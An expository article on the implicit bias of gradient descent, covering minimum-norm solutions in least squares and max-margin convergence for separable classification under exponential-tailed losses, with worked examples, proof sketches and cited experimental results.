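# Gradient descent and minimum-norm solutions in deep networks: the dynamical-systems account of implicit regularisation

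## Background: many solutions fit the data, and training picks one

Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training method rather than from a penalty in the loss. Researchers have studied it most in deep neural networks, which usually have more weights than training examples. Infinitely many choices of weights therefore fit the data, and many of them predict badly on new data, yet ordinary training tends to find one that predicts well. One proposed explanation treats training as a dynamical system, in which a differential equation moves the weights through a high-dimensional space towards the fit with the smallest weights. This has a short proof for linear regression, but only part of it has been proved for deep networks.

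### Weights, loss and gradient flow

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which are the adjustable numbers, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Write w for the list of all the weights and f(x; w) for the network's output on an input x. Training needs n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and a loss, a function L(w) that is small when the outputs match the labels. In regression, where the labels are real numbers, the usual choice is the square loss:

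L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²

Classification normally uses losses of another shape, which approach zero without reaching it.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights the opposite way:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ∇L(wₖ)

The number η is the step size. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Rearranging the update gives (wₖ₊₁ − wₖ)/η = −∇L(wₖ), and the left side is a rate of change if η counts as a short interval of time. As η shrinks to zero, the steps merge into a smooth curve w(t) that obeys

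dw/dt = −∇L(w)

This equation is gradient flow. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) point out that gradient descent is the forward Euler method, a basic numerical method for solving differential equations, applied to this flow. For linear regression, they also show that the gap between the steps and the curve over a fixed stretch of time is bounded in proportion to the step size. Theorists like the flow because it has no step size and they can look for its conserved quantities and resting points. A result about the flow does not automatically hold for the larger steps of real training.

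A network is overparametrised when it has more weights than it needs to fit the training examples. A setting of the weights that fits every training example is an interpolating solution. Classical estimates of prediction error depend on a complexity term that, for a fixed architecture, grows roughly with the number of weights. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, call these estimates void once the weights outnumber the examples.

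### The random-label puzzle

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how serious the problem is by training standard image-recognition networks on random labels. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and kept the same training settings as for the true labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing.

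The same network, trained on the true labels with no explicit regularisation, also reached 100% accuracy on the training images and scored 85.75% on the test images. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) raised test accuracy to 89.05%, a small but useful gain. Removing batch normalisation, a rescaling of each layer's outputs that often improves prediction, lowered test accuracy by less than four points. The pattern held on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels there. With true labels and no explicit regularisation, it classified 59.80% of test images correctly, where guessing would give 0.1%.

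It is unsurprising that such networks can fit noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d, which comes to about 102,000 weights for CIFAR-10 at the image size they used. It is more surprising that gradient descent finds these fits so easily, and that networks trained the same way predict well when the labels are meaningful.

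Learning theory traditionally explains good prediction by limits on what a model can fit. If the set of functions that training can reach is small enough, then with high probability training error and test error are close for every function in the set at once. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), the random-label experiment shows that this explanation can't be saved by supposing that networks, despite their many weights, only ever reach a simple subset of functions. A simple subset would not have contained a function that fit the random labels, so the failure to predict would have shown up as training error, but the networks fit those labels in training.

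A standard measure of this capacity is Rademacher complexity, the average, over random labellings with plus and minus one, of the best correlation that any function in the set achieves with the labels. For a set that can fit every labelling, it is about 1, and the resulting bound on test error is trivial. Both runs used the same architecture and optimiser, and only the labels differed. An explanation of the 85.75% therefore has to involve the particular solution that training finds on real labels.

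### Why the size of the weights might matter

The norm of a weight vector is its length, ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …). In a linear model, whose output is the inner product w·x, if two inputs differ by a vector δ, their outputs differ by at most ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖. A linear function with small weights therefore cannot give very different outputs for similar inputs, as fitting arbitrary labels on those inputs would require.

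The number of weights is a much worse guide to capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the functions sin(αx), which have a single parameter, α. There are arbitrarily large sets of points on which the signs of these functions produce every possible labelling, so one parameter is enough for unlimited capacity.

Bounds based on the norm need not depend on the number of weights. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) review several in *Deep learning*. For a two-layer network with a bounded, gently sloping activation function and d inputs between −1 and 1, suppose the absolute weights into each hidden unit sum to at most B and those on the output sum to at most one. The Rademacher complexity is then at most B√(2 log(2d)/n), however many hidden units the network has. For ReLU networks with L layers, each with a weight matrix of norm at most B, the bound is proportional to √L·Bᴸ/√n, which also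 stays the same when neurons are added and the norms are held fixed.

So a training method that kept the norm low would be a natural candidate for the missing control on complexity. However, these theorems apply to whole sets of functions below a given norm, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem yet shows that the low norm of one particular interpolating solution leads to good prediction. Whether training finds a low-norm solution is a separate question, which has an exact answer in the simplest model.

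### Least squares: the flow never leaves the span of the inputs

Take a linear model f(x; w) = w·x with d weights and fewer than d training examples. Put the training inputs into a matrix X, one per row, and the labels into a vector y. The square loss is then ½‖Xw − y‖², and gradient flow reads

dw/dt = −Xᵀ(Xw − y)

Suppose an exact fit exists. Since there are more unknowns than equations, there are infinitely many.

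The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the training inputs, with each input scaled in proportion to the current error on its example. The weights can therefore move only within the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. A path that starts at zero stays in the span, because zero lies in it. The vector of errors r = Xw − y obeys dr/dt = −XXᵀr and decays exponentially to zero, so the path ends at an exact fit, w*, that lies in the span.

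The rest is Pythagoras, as in the proof that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives. Any other exact fit has the form w* + z with Xz = 0. That condition makes z perpendicular to every training input and hence to w*, so

‖w* + z‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖z‖²

Every other exact fit has a larger norm than w*, so w* is the minimum-norm solution. Its formula is w* = X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. When no training input is a weighted sum of the others, X⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

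The argument also holds for finite steps, provided they are small enough to converge, because each update still adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Zhang and colleagues noted that the same is true of stochastic gradient descent. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) extends the span argument beyond the square loss to any loss that depends on the weights only through Xw. With the square loss, the path also ends at a finite point.

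One equation in two unknowns is enough to see all this. Let the only training example have input (1, 2) and label 5, so that the exact fits form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The points (5, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2.5) all lie on it. The flow can move the weights only along the direction (1, 2), and the error shrinks like e^(−5t). From (0, 0) the path is

w(t) = (1 − e^(−5t)) · (1, 2)

This is a straight line to (1, 2), the point on the solution line nearest the origin, with squared norm 5. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 halves the error at every step and goes through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) as it converges to the same point.

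Ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm solution as its explicit penalty on the norm weakens. It minimises ½‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the minimiser is 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2), which is about (0.83, 1.67) for λ = 1 and (0.98, 1.96) for λ = 0.1, and tends to (1, 2) as λ goes to zero. In general, the ridge solution (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy tends to X⁺y as λ goes to zero. Gradient flow from zero converges to the same limit without any penalty.

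The two methods are also close before the limit. Each eigenvalue s of XᵀX measures how strongly the training inputs vary along one direction (in the example, s = 5 along (1, 2)). At time t the flow has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the distance to w* in that direction, while ridge regression covers s/(s + λ). Ali and colleagues proved that, with λ set to 1/t, the flow's expected squared error in estimating the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. Stopping early therefore acts much like a penalty. They trace this idea to work on inverse problems in 1974.

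Minimum-norm fits can predict well too. Zhang and colleagues computed one for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a kernel method. This amounts to linear regression on a large fixed set of features of each image. The fit matched the training labels exactly and had a test error of 1.2%, and adding a ridge penalty did not lower the error. They cautioned that the norm does not predict which of two such fits will do better.

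### The start matters

If training on the same example starts from (2, 0), the initial error is −3. The weights again move only along (1, 2), and they stop at (2.6, 1.2). This solution also fits the training example exactly, since 2.6 + 2.4 = 5, but its squared norm is 8.2.

Splitting the starting point into a part along (1, 2) and a part perpendicular to it gives (2, 0) = (0.4, 0.8) + (1.6, −0.8). Training changes the first part to (1, 2) and leaves the second unchanged, which adds the extra 3.2 to the squared norm. Equivalently, training conserves the quantity 2w₁ − w₂, which equals 4 throughout.

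Petersen and Zech state that gradient descent with a small enough step ends at w* plus the component of the starting point that is perpendicular to every training input. Bartlett and colleagues describe this endpoint as the exact fit closest to the starting point. It is the minimum-norm solution w* when the starting point is zero or anywhere else in the span of the training inputs. In ridge regression with any fixed λ > 0, gradient descent on the penalised loss reaches the same point from every start, and Petersen and Zech show that this point is at most a constant times λ away from w*. Gradient descent without a penalty therefore matches the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero only if it starts in the span.

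The leftover component changes predictions. On the new input (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), the fit (1, 2) outputs 0 and the fit (2.6, 1.2) outputs 4. The training data contain no information about that direction, so the 4 comes entirely from the initial weights. Neural networks start from random weights rather than zero. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) observes that, in the linear case, these random weights set the component that the data do not constrain, and gradient descent does not change it. Because training does not enlarge that component, it regularises mildly, but the final weights are near the minimum-norm solution only if the initial weights are small.

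Which solution training picks also depends on the form of the model. Zhao considers weights that are squares of other numbers, wᵢ = uᵢ², with gradient flow acting on the u's. From a tiny positive start with equal weights, the flow tends towards the non-negative exact fit with the smallest *sum* of weights. In the example, that is (0, 2.5) rather than (1, 2), although the equation is the same. Deep networks multiply the weights of one layer by those of the next, so there too the available directions of motion change as the weights change, and the path is not confined to a fixed span.

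Poggio, Liao and Banburski (2020), in *Complexity control by gradient descent in deep networks*, argued that something like the linear result holds for deep networks trained with the exponential-type losses used in classification. They conjectured that it fails for the square loss in networks with more than two layers. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, report that even with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, whether the minimum-norm result holds under the square loss depends on the data: it is exact for mutually perpendicular inputs, approximate for random high-dimensional inputs, and false in the worst case.

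## A linear classifier under the exponential loss: the weights grow for ever but their direction settles

Unlike least squares, the usual classification losses give training no finite point to end at. Let every label yᵢ be +1 or −1, and let a linear classifier predict the sign of w·x. The exponential loss is

L(w) = Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)

The logistic loss replaces each term exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) with log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)), which is almost equal to the original term when that term is small. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for more than two classes, generalises the logistic loss. All three losses have an exponential tail, so the loss on an example falls like exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) once the classifier classifies it correctly with high confidence. We write zᵢ for yᵢxᵢ, so the classifier is right about example i exactly when w·zᵢ is positive.

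### No finite weights minimise the loss

Suppose that some vector v separates the data, so v·zᵢ > 0 for every example. Such a vector usually exists when a linear model is overparametrised. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, the minimum-norm least-squares fit X⁺y separates the data, because its outputs equal the labels. Replacing v by 2v squares every term exp(−v·zᵢ), and since each term is below one, the loss falls. Scaling v up further brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but every term stays positive, so no finite weights attain zero.

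Gradient descent cannot get stuck at some other finite point either. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show this by taking the inner product of v with the gradient:

v·∇L(w) = −Σᵢ exp(−w·zᵢ) v·zᵢ

Every term in the sum is positive, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient to zero. Therefore ‖w‖ and each w·zᵢ must go to infinity, and the loss goes to zero.

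Multiplying the weights by a positive number does not change the predicted labels, so the labels depend only on the direction w/‖w‖. This direction can converge even though w does not. Many directions separate the data, so we still need to determine which one training approaches.

### The largest margin is the smallest norm

The margin of w is its smallest value of w·zᵢ over the training examples. Doubling the weights doubles the margin, so a fair comparison of directions needs the normalised margin,

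minᵢ w·zᵢ / ‖w‖

For weights that separate the data, this is the distance from the boundary w·x = 0 to the nearest training input. The support vectors are the examples that attain the minimum.

Maximising the normalised margin gives the same direction as minimising the norm subject to a margin of at least one. To see why, take a direction u of length one with margin m > 0. A multiple cu has margin cm, so the shortest multiple with margin at least one is u/m, and its norm is 1/m. The direction with the largest m therefore gives the smallest norm. Write ŵ for this minimum-norm solution:

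ŵ = the w that minimises ‖w‖ subject to w·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every i

If γ is the largest normalised margin, then ‖ŵ‖ = 1/γ. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) states the same equivalence for two different norms on weight matrices. The hard-margin support vector machine, an older classification method, solves the problem that defines ŵ.

Only one direction achieves the maximum margin γ. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. If two different unit vectors both had margin γ, their average would have margin at least γ and length below one. Rescaling the average to unit length would then give a margin larger than γ, which contradicts γ being the maximum.

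"Minimum norm" thus means something different here than in regression. The norm of the weights grows without limit, but their direction approaches that of the smallest weights with margin one.

### The theorem and the idea of its proof

Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps of gradient descent

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the residual ρ(t) grows at most like log log t. For almost all datasets it stays bounded; the exceptions have probability zero if the inputs come from a continuous distribution. Since ŵ log t outgrows the residual, w/‖w‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

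The theorem assumes that some w separates the data, that the loss on each example is smooth and decreases to zero, and that its derivative has an exponential tail. The step size must be fixed and below a limit that depends on the curvature of the loss and the size of the inputs. The exponential loss has unbounded curvature, but a step size below 1/L(w(0)) is enough for it. The loss does not have to be convex, and training can start anywhere. In parallel work, Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, also proved convergence in direction, including for the exceptional datasets.

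The reason lies in the form of the gradient. For the exponential loss,

−∇L(w) = Σᵢ exp(−w·zᵢ) zᵢ

so each update adds a weighted sum of the zᵢ, and the examples with the smallest w·zᵢ get the largest coefficients. Suppose the direction settles on some unit vector u. If one example has u·zᵢ larger than the minimum by 0.1, its coefficient is smaller than a support vector's by a factor of about e^(−0.1‖w‖), which goes to zero as the norm grows. In the end only the support vectors push the weights. The starting point and the early updates are a vanishing share of an ever longer vector, so u must itself be a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Rescaling u to margin one gives a vector ŵ with

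ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ, where αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless ŵ·zᵢ = 1

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a minimum under constraints. In the linear problem they are enough to guarantee the minimum. If v is any other vector with margin at least one, then

v·ŵ = Σᵢ αᵢ v·zᵢ ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ = Σᵢ αᵢ ŵ·zᵢ = ‖ŵ‖²

and because v·ŵ is at most ‖v‖‖ŵ‖, v cannot be shorter than ŵ. This step relies on the outputs being linear in the weights.

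The logarithm comes from matching two rates. If w is close to ŵ log t, a support vector's coefficient is about exp(−log t) = 1/t, which is also the rate at which log t grows. The sketch assumed that the direction has a limit, but the full proof does not need this assumption. It substitutes ŵ log t + ρ(t) into the update, shows that the leading 1/t terms cancel, and bounds the remainder by a convergent series (with extra terms for the exceptional datasets).

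The limiting direction does not depend on the initial weights, even though training, as in least squares, never changes their component perpendicular to the inputs. Soudry and colleagues solve the gradient flow for a single example with input (1, 0), where w₁ = log(t + e^(w₁(0))) and w₂ stays at w₂(0). Because w₁ keeps growing, w₂'s share of the direction shrinks to zero, but only like 1/log t, so the initial weights can affect the direction for a very long time.

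### Three inputs, solved exactly

Take the inputs (1, 0), counted twice, and (0, 1), all with label +1. The loss is 2e^(−w₁) + e^(−w₂), and gradient flow splits into two separate equations:

dw₁/dt = 2e^(−w₁), dw₂/dt = e^(−w₂)

The first says that e^(w₁) grows at the constant rate 2, and the second that e^(w₂) grows at the constant rate 1. From a start at zero,

w₁ = log(2t + 1), w₂ = log(t + 1)

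The minimum-norm solution must satisfy w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1, so ŵ = (1, 1), which lies on the diagonal. Its normalised margin is 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, and all three examples are support vectors.

| Time t | Loss | Norm of w | Normalised margin | Angle from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10.3 | 0.673 | 2.7° |
| 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 20.0 | 0.690 | 1.4° |
| 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 39.6 | 0.698 | 0.7° |

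The flow starts in the direction (2, 1), 18.4° from the diagonal, because the repeated input contributes twice as much to the initial gradient. By t = 10 the angle has fallen to 6.8°. After that, each halving of the angle requires roughly squaring the elapsed time, so the angle would not reach 0.1° until about t = 10⁸⁶.

Here the residual w − ŵ log t tends to (log 2, 0). Counting an input twice thus makes w₁ larger than w₂ by an amount that approaches log 2, which becomes negligible relative to the weights as they grow. An example that is not a support vector has even less influence. Suppose the data also contained the input (2, 2) with label +1. The solution ŵ would still be (1, 1), where this example has w·z = 4. At the weights the flow above reaches at t = 10³, the new example's coefficient in the gradient would be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 10⁻³ for (0, 1).

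### The loss converges much faster than the direction

Soudry and colleagues showed that, for almost every dataset, the distance between w/‖w‖ and its limit falls like 1/log t, and so does the gap between the normalised margin and its maximum. The loss falls like 1/t. They also gave an example in which these rates are exact. Halving the remaining error in direction therefore requires the loss to fall to roughly its square, for example from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹².

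Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, includes a short derivation of the rate for the loss under gradient flow. Scale the inputs to length at most one and let ℒ be the average exponential loss. The gradient has length ℒ times the length of a weighted average of the zᵢ. That average has length at most one, and at least γ, because every zᵢ has an inner product of at least γ with the best direction. Hence γℒ ≤ ‖∇ℒ‖ ≤ ℒ. Along the flow dℒ/dt = −‖∇ℒ‖², so 1/ℒ rises at a rate between γ² and 1, and

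1/(1/ℒ(0) + t) ≤ ℒ(t) ≤ 1/(1/ℒ(0) + γ²t)

Each w·zᵢ is at most ‖w‖, so ℒ is at least e^(−‖w‖), and therefore ‖w‖ is at least log(1/ℒ(0) + γ²t). The norm grows logarithmically, which limits how fast the loss can fall.

The limiting direction may still matter in training runs of ordinary length, even though getting within a tenth of a degree of it takes 10⁸⁶ units of time. Bao's simulations suggest that most of the turning happens early, while the norm is still small, as in the example. The accompanying theorem guarantees only that, early on, the cosine of the angle to the best direction reaches about √γ, which is far from one when the margin is small. The early path can also follow a different margin from the final one. *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (2022) describes a dataset in which a few rare points make the overall margin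 tiny, but the much larger margin of the common points governs the early steps.

The direction settles faster with larger steps. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that with a fixed step size the exponential tail gives the best rate within a broad family of losses, and that some heavier tails lead to a different direction. They also showed that if each step is divided by the size of the gradient, which keeps the weights moving at a steady speed, the margin gap falls at least as fast as log t/√t. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), later work improved this rate to 1/t, and to log t/t² for accelerated methods. Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, can approach a different direction from gradient descent.

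### The same limit from a vanishing penalty

The limit of ridge regression under a vanishing penalty has a counterpart in classification. Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and colleagues with showing in 2004 that, if one adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, the direction of the minimiser tends to that of ŵ as λ goes to zero. In the three-input example, the penalised minimiser satisfies w₁e^(w₁) = 2/λ and w₂e^(w₂) = 1/λ. As λ goes to zero, w₁ − w₂ tends to log 2, as it does along the flow.

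Wu and colleagues compared the two paths at finite times. When gradient descent starts from zero and λ = 1/(step size × number of steps), the angle between the two solutions is never more than 45°, and their norms differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. These bounds are loose, but they hold for every smooth convex loss. For separable data, the angle goes to zero. If the support vectors also span the same space as all the inputs, so does the distance between the paths for a suitable choice of λ at each time, even though both paths diverge. Wu and colleagues also constructed a dataset of two examples in which that distance grows without limit.

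The L2 norm in these results comes from gradient descent, not from the loss. Bartlett and colleagues point to AdaBoost, an older algorithm that lowers the same exponential loss by changing one weight at a time. With small enough steps, its weights converge in direction to those with the largest margin relative to the sum of their absolute values, rather than their L2 norm. Researchers had noticed that AdaBoost kept increasing the margins of its training examples after classifying them all correctly, and this observation partly motivated the theory of large-margin classification.

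Part of the result still holds when no linear classifier separates the whole dataset. Ji and Telgarsky showed that the data determine a largest subset that a direction can separate without changing the outputs on the other examples. On those other examples, the loss has a finite minimiser, v̄. If the separable subset is not empty, gradient descent follows a ray that starts at v̄ and points in the maximum-margin direction for that subset. If it is empty, the weights converge to v̄.

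### Test loss can rise while test error falls

Because the norm keeps growing, a single test example that the limiting direction ŵ gets wrong is enough to make the test loss rise without limit, even if the improving direction corrects other mistakes during training. Suppose that ŵ·z = −a for such an example z, with a > 0. Since w is close to ŵ log t, the logistic loss on z is about a log t, which grows for ever, while the losses on the examples that ŵ gets right go to zero.

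In the three-input example, the test error can fall while the test loss rises. With two test examples, (1, −2) and (−1, 1.08), both labelled +1, the classifier's outputs at t = 10³ are −6.2 and −0.14. It gets both wrong, and the average logistic loss is 3.5. At t = 10⁶ the outputs are −13.1 and 0.41. The classifier now gets the second example right, which halves the test error, but the average loss has almost doubled, to 6.8.

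Soudry and colleagues concluded that practitioners should use the error on held-out data, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the test loss into calibration error, which adjusting the predicted probabilities after training could remove, and refinement error, which would remain. When they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest values at different times. For a linear classifier, the norm of the weights sets the confidence of the predictions and their direction sets the labels, so dividing all outputs by one constant, chosen on held-out data, can undo much of the overconfidence without changing any label.

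Longer training does not always lower the test error. Wu and colleagues studied logistic regression with more dimensions than examples and with partly random labels, so that even the best classifier makes mistakes. If gradient descent runs for ever in this setting, the expected logistic loss on new data goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by a fixed amount. If it stops at the right time, the loss approaches its lowest possible value and the error in the probabilities goes to zero as the number of examples grows. For a broad class of such problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while polynomially many are enough with early stopping. The largest margin on noisy training labels can therefore be a poor target. The right stopping time depends on the true weights, which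 are unknown in practice, so the result shows what early stopping could achieve but not how to choose when to stop.

### An early experiment on CIFAR-10

Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a deep network. They trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with cross-entropy and no explicit regularisation. Their theorem extends to several classes, but only for linear classifiers, so it does not cover this network. The norm in the table is for the last layer's weights.

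| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm doubled while the number of epochs grew eightyfold, which is consistent with roughly logarithmic growth. The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, so the two moved in opposite directions, as the linear theory predicts.

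The table is weaker evidence that a growing margin improves predictions. Most of the fall in validation error came by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, the network classified every training image correctly, and the validation error changed by only 0.02 percentage points. The training loss fell by a factor of about 67 between epochs 400 and 4,000, which is faster than the approximately 1/t decay that Soudry and colleagues describe.

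Their theorem extends to one layer of a deep network under strong conditions. Gradient descent must train only that layer and bring the loss to zero, and the inputs to the ReLUs must eventually stop changing sign. The output is then linear in the layer's weights, and their direction converges to that of the layer's minimum-norm solution. The extension does not cover the CIFAR-10 run, where all the layers changed together.

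## What the tail of the loss does

The maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers assumes a loss with an exponential tail. On separable data, the weights grow for ever under any smooth loss that decreases towards zero without reaching it, but their direction depends on how quickly the loss flattens.

The loss on one example is ℓ(u), where u = w·z is the label times the output. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of every zᵢ to the weights. That multiple is proportional to −ℓ′(w·zᵢ), the steepness of the loss at w·zᵢ, which we call the example's gradient weight.

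### Which losses have an exponential tail

Soudry and colleagues say that −ℓ′ has a tight exponential tail if there are positive constants a, c and μ such that, for all large u,

c(1 − e^(−μu)) e^(−au) ≤ −ℓ′(u) ≤ c(1 + e^(−μu)) e^(−au)

So the relative difference from a pure exponential must shrink exponentially. The values of a and c don't matter, because rescaling the inputs and the step size sets both to 1.

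The exponential loss meets the definition exactly. The logistic loss also meets it, since −ℓ′(u) = 1/(1 + e^u) lies between (1 − e^(−u))e^(−u) and e^(−u). With several classes, the cross-entropy on an example is log(1 + Σₖ e^(−gₖ)), where the lead gₖ is the correct class's output minus wrong class k's output. When the leads are large, this is almost Σₖ e^(−gₖ), so each wrong class acts like one more example under the exponential loss, and the margin is the smallest lead.

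Other losses don't meet the definition. The gradient weight of the probit loss, which comes from the normal distribution, falls roughly like e^(−u²/2), faster than any exponential. The loss 1/u falls much more slowly than an exponential. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), reaches zero at u = 1, so gradient descent without a penalty typically stops at finite weights that depend on the initial weights.

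### Gaps against ratios

Suppose the weights have norm R and two examples have normalised outputs m₁ < m₂, so that their actual outputs are Rm₁ and Rm₂. The second example's gradient weight, divided by the first's, is

- e^(−(m₂ − m₁)R) for the exponential loss
- (m₁/m₂)^(b+1) for the power-law loss u^(−b)

The first ratio depends on the gap between the outputs, which widens as the weights grow. With m₁ = 0.7 and m₂ = 0.8, it is 0.37 at R = 10 and about 0.00005 at R = 100. For the loss 1/u, the ratio is 0.77 at every norm. Under a power law, therefore, examples far from the boundary keep affecting the direction, and the limiting direction combines all the examples, not just the support vectors.

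The three-input example, with (1, 0) counted twice and (0, 1) once, shows the effect. Take ℓ(u) = 1/u for u above 1, continued below 1 by the straight line 2 − u. Once both weights exceed 1, gradient flow obeys

dw₁/dt = 2/w₁², dw₂/dt = 1/w₂²

and from a start at zero the solution is w₁³ = 6t − 2 and w₂³ = 3t − 2. The ratio w₁/w₂ tends to the cube root of 2, about 1.26. The minimum-norm direction is the diagonal, where the ratio is 1, so the weights stay about 6.6° away from it for ever. Their normalised margin tends to 0.62 instead of 0.707.

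At t = 10 the two losses give nearly the same angle, 6.9° for 1/u and 6.8° for the exponential loss. The direction then hardly moves under 1/u, but keeps turning towards the diagonal under the exponential loss. Counting the input (1, 0) twice adds only a constant to w₁ under the exponential loss, whereas under 1/u it multiplies w₁ by 1.26, a factor that does not shrink as the weights grow.

A steeper power law reduces the error but does not remove it. For the loss u^(−b), the ratio tends to 2^(1/(b+2)), which leaves an angle of 1.7° for b = 10 and 0.2° for b = 100. Adding the example (2, 2), which is not a support vector and so does not affect ŵ, changes the limiting angle under the loss 1/u from 6.6° to 6.4°.

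The error also occurs without a repeated input. Nacson and colleagues solved the flow under the same loss for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), each counted once. The minimum-norm solution has w₁/w₂ = 2, but the ratio again tends to 1.26, so the direction is 12° off.

### The regularisation path

We can find these limits without following the training. For each number B, let w̄(B) be the weights that minimise the loss among all weights of norm at most B. As B grows, w̄(B) traces a curve called the regularisation path. Minimising the loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² traces the same curve as λ goes to zero. The path depends on the data, the loss and the norm, but not on any training algorithm.

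At w̄(B) the negative gradient must point straight outwards, since otherwise moving along the sphere of radius B would lower the loss. In the three-input example with loss 1/u, this condition is w₁/w₂ = (2/w₁²)/(1/w₂²), so (w₁/w₂)³ = 2, which is also the limit under gradient flow. The path w̄(B) and gradient flow also agree under the exponential loss, where both tend to the diagonal.

Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, proved that for linear classifiers, if either gradient descent or the regularisation path converges in direction, the other converges to the same direction. They assume that the loss is convex and strictly decreases to zero, that no finite weights minimise the total loss, and that the step size is small.

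Half of the proof rests on a property of convex functions. Along gradient flow, for any fixed point v,

d/dt ½‖w − v‖² = ∇L(w)·(v − w) ≤ L(v) − L(w)

so the flow never moves away from a point with lower loss. Take v = w̄(B). Until the flow leaves the ball of radius B, its distance to w̄(B) cannot increase. Now suppose that the flow goes to infinity in the direction ū while w̄(B) points elsewhere for arbitrarily large B. A path along ū comes closest to w̄(B) before it reaches radius B and then moves away from it, which is a contradiction.

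For the other half, suppose that the regularisation path has limiting direction ū. For any α > 0, once ‖w‖ is large enough, the loss at (1 + α)‖w‖ū is no higher than at w. Taking v to be this point in the inequality shows that the flow's speed along ū is at least 1/(1 + α) times the rate at which ‖w‖ grows. Since α can be arbitrarily small, almost all the growth is eventually along ū.

### How fast the tail must fall

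Since the path is easier to analyse than training, it gives a simple test for the loss. The 2004 result of Rosset and colleagues, that the path tends to the maximum-margin direction, holds for any decreasing loss such that, for every ε between 0 and 1,

ℓ((1 − ε)u)/ℓ(u) → ∞ as u → ∞

Let γ be the largest normalised margin. At norm B, the maximum-margin direction has a total loss of at most nℓ(γB), where n is the number of examples. A direction whose margin is smaller by a fraction ε has a loss of at least ℓ((1 − ε)γB) on its worst example alone. If ℓ((1 − ε)γB)/ℓ(γB) goes to infinity as B grows, the second direction eventually has the higher total loss, however large n is.

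The exponential loss passes the test because its ratio is e^(εu). The slower tail e^(−√u) also passes, but u^(−b) fails because its ratio is the constant (1 − ε)^(−b). An exponential tail is therefore sufficient for the maximum-margin limit but not necessary.

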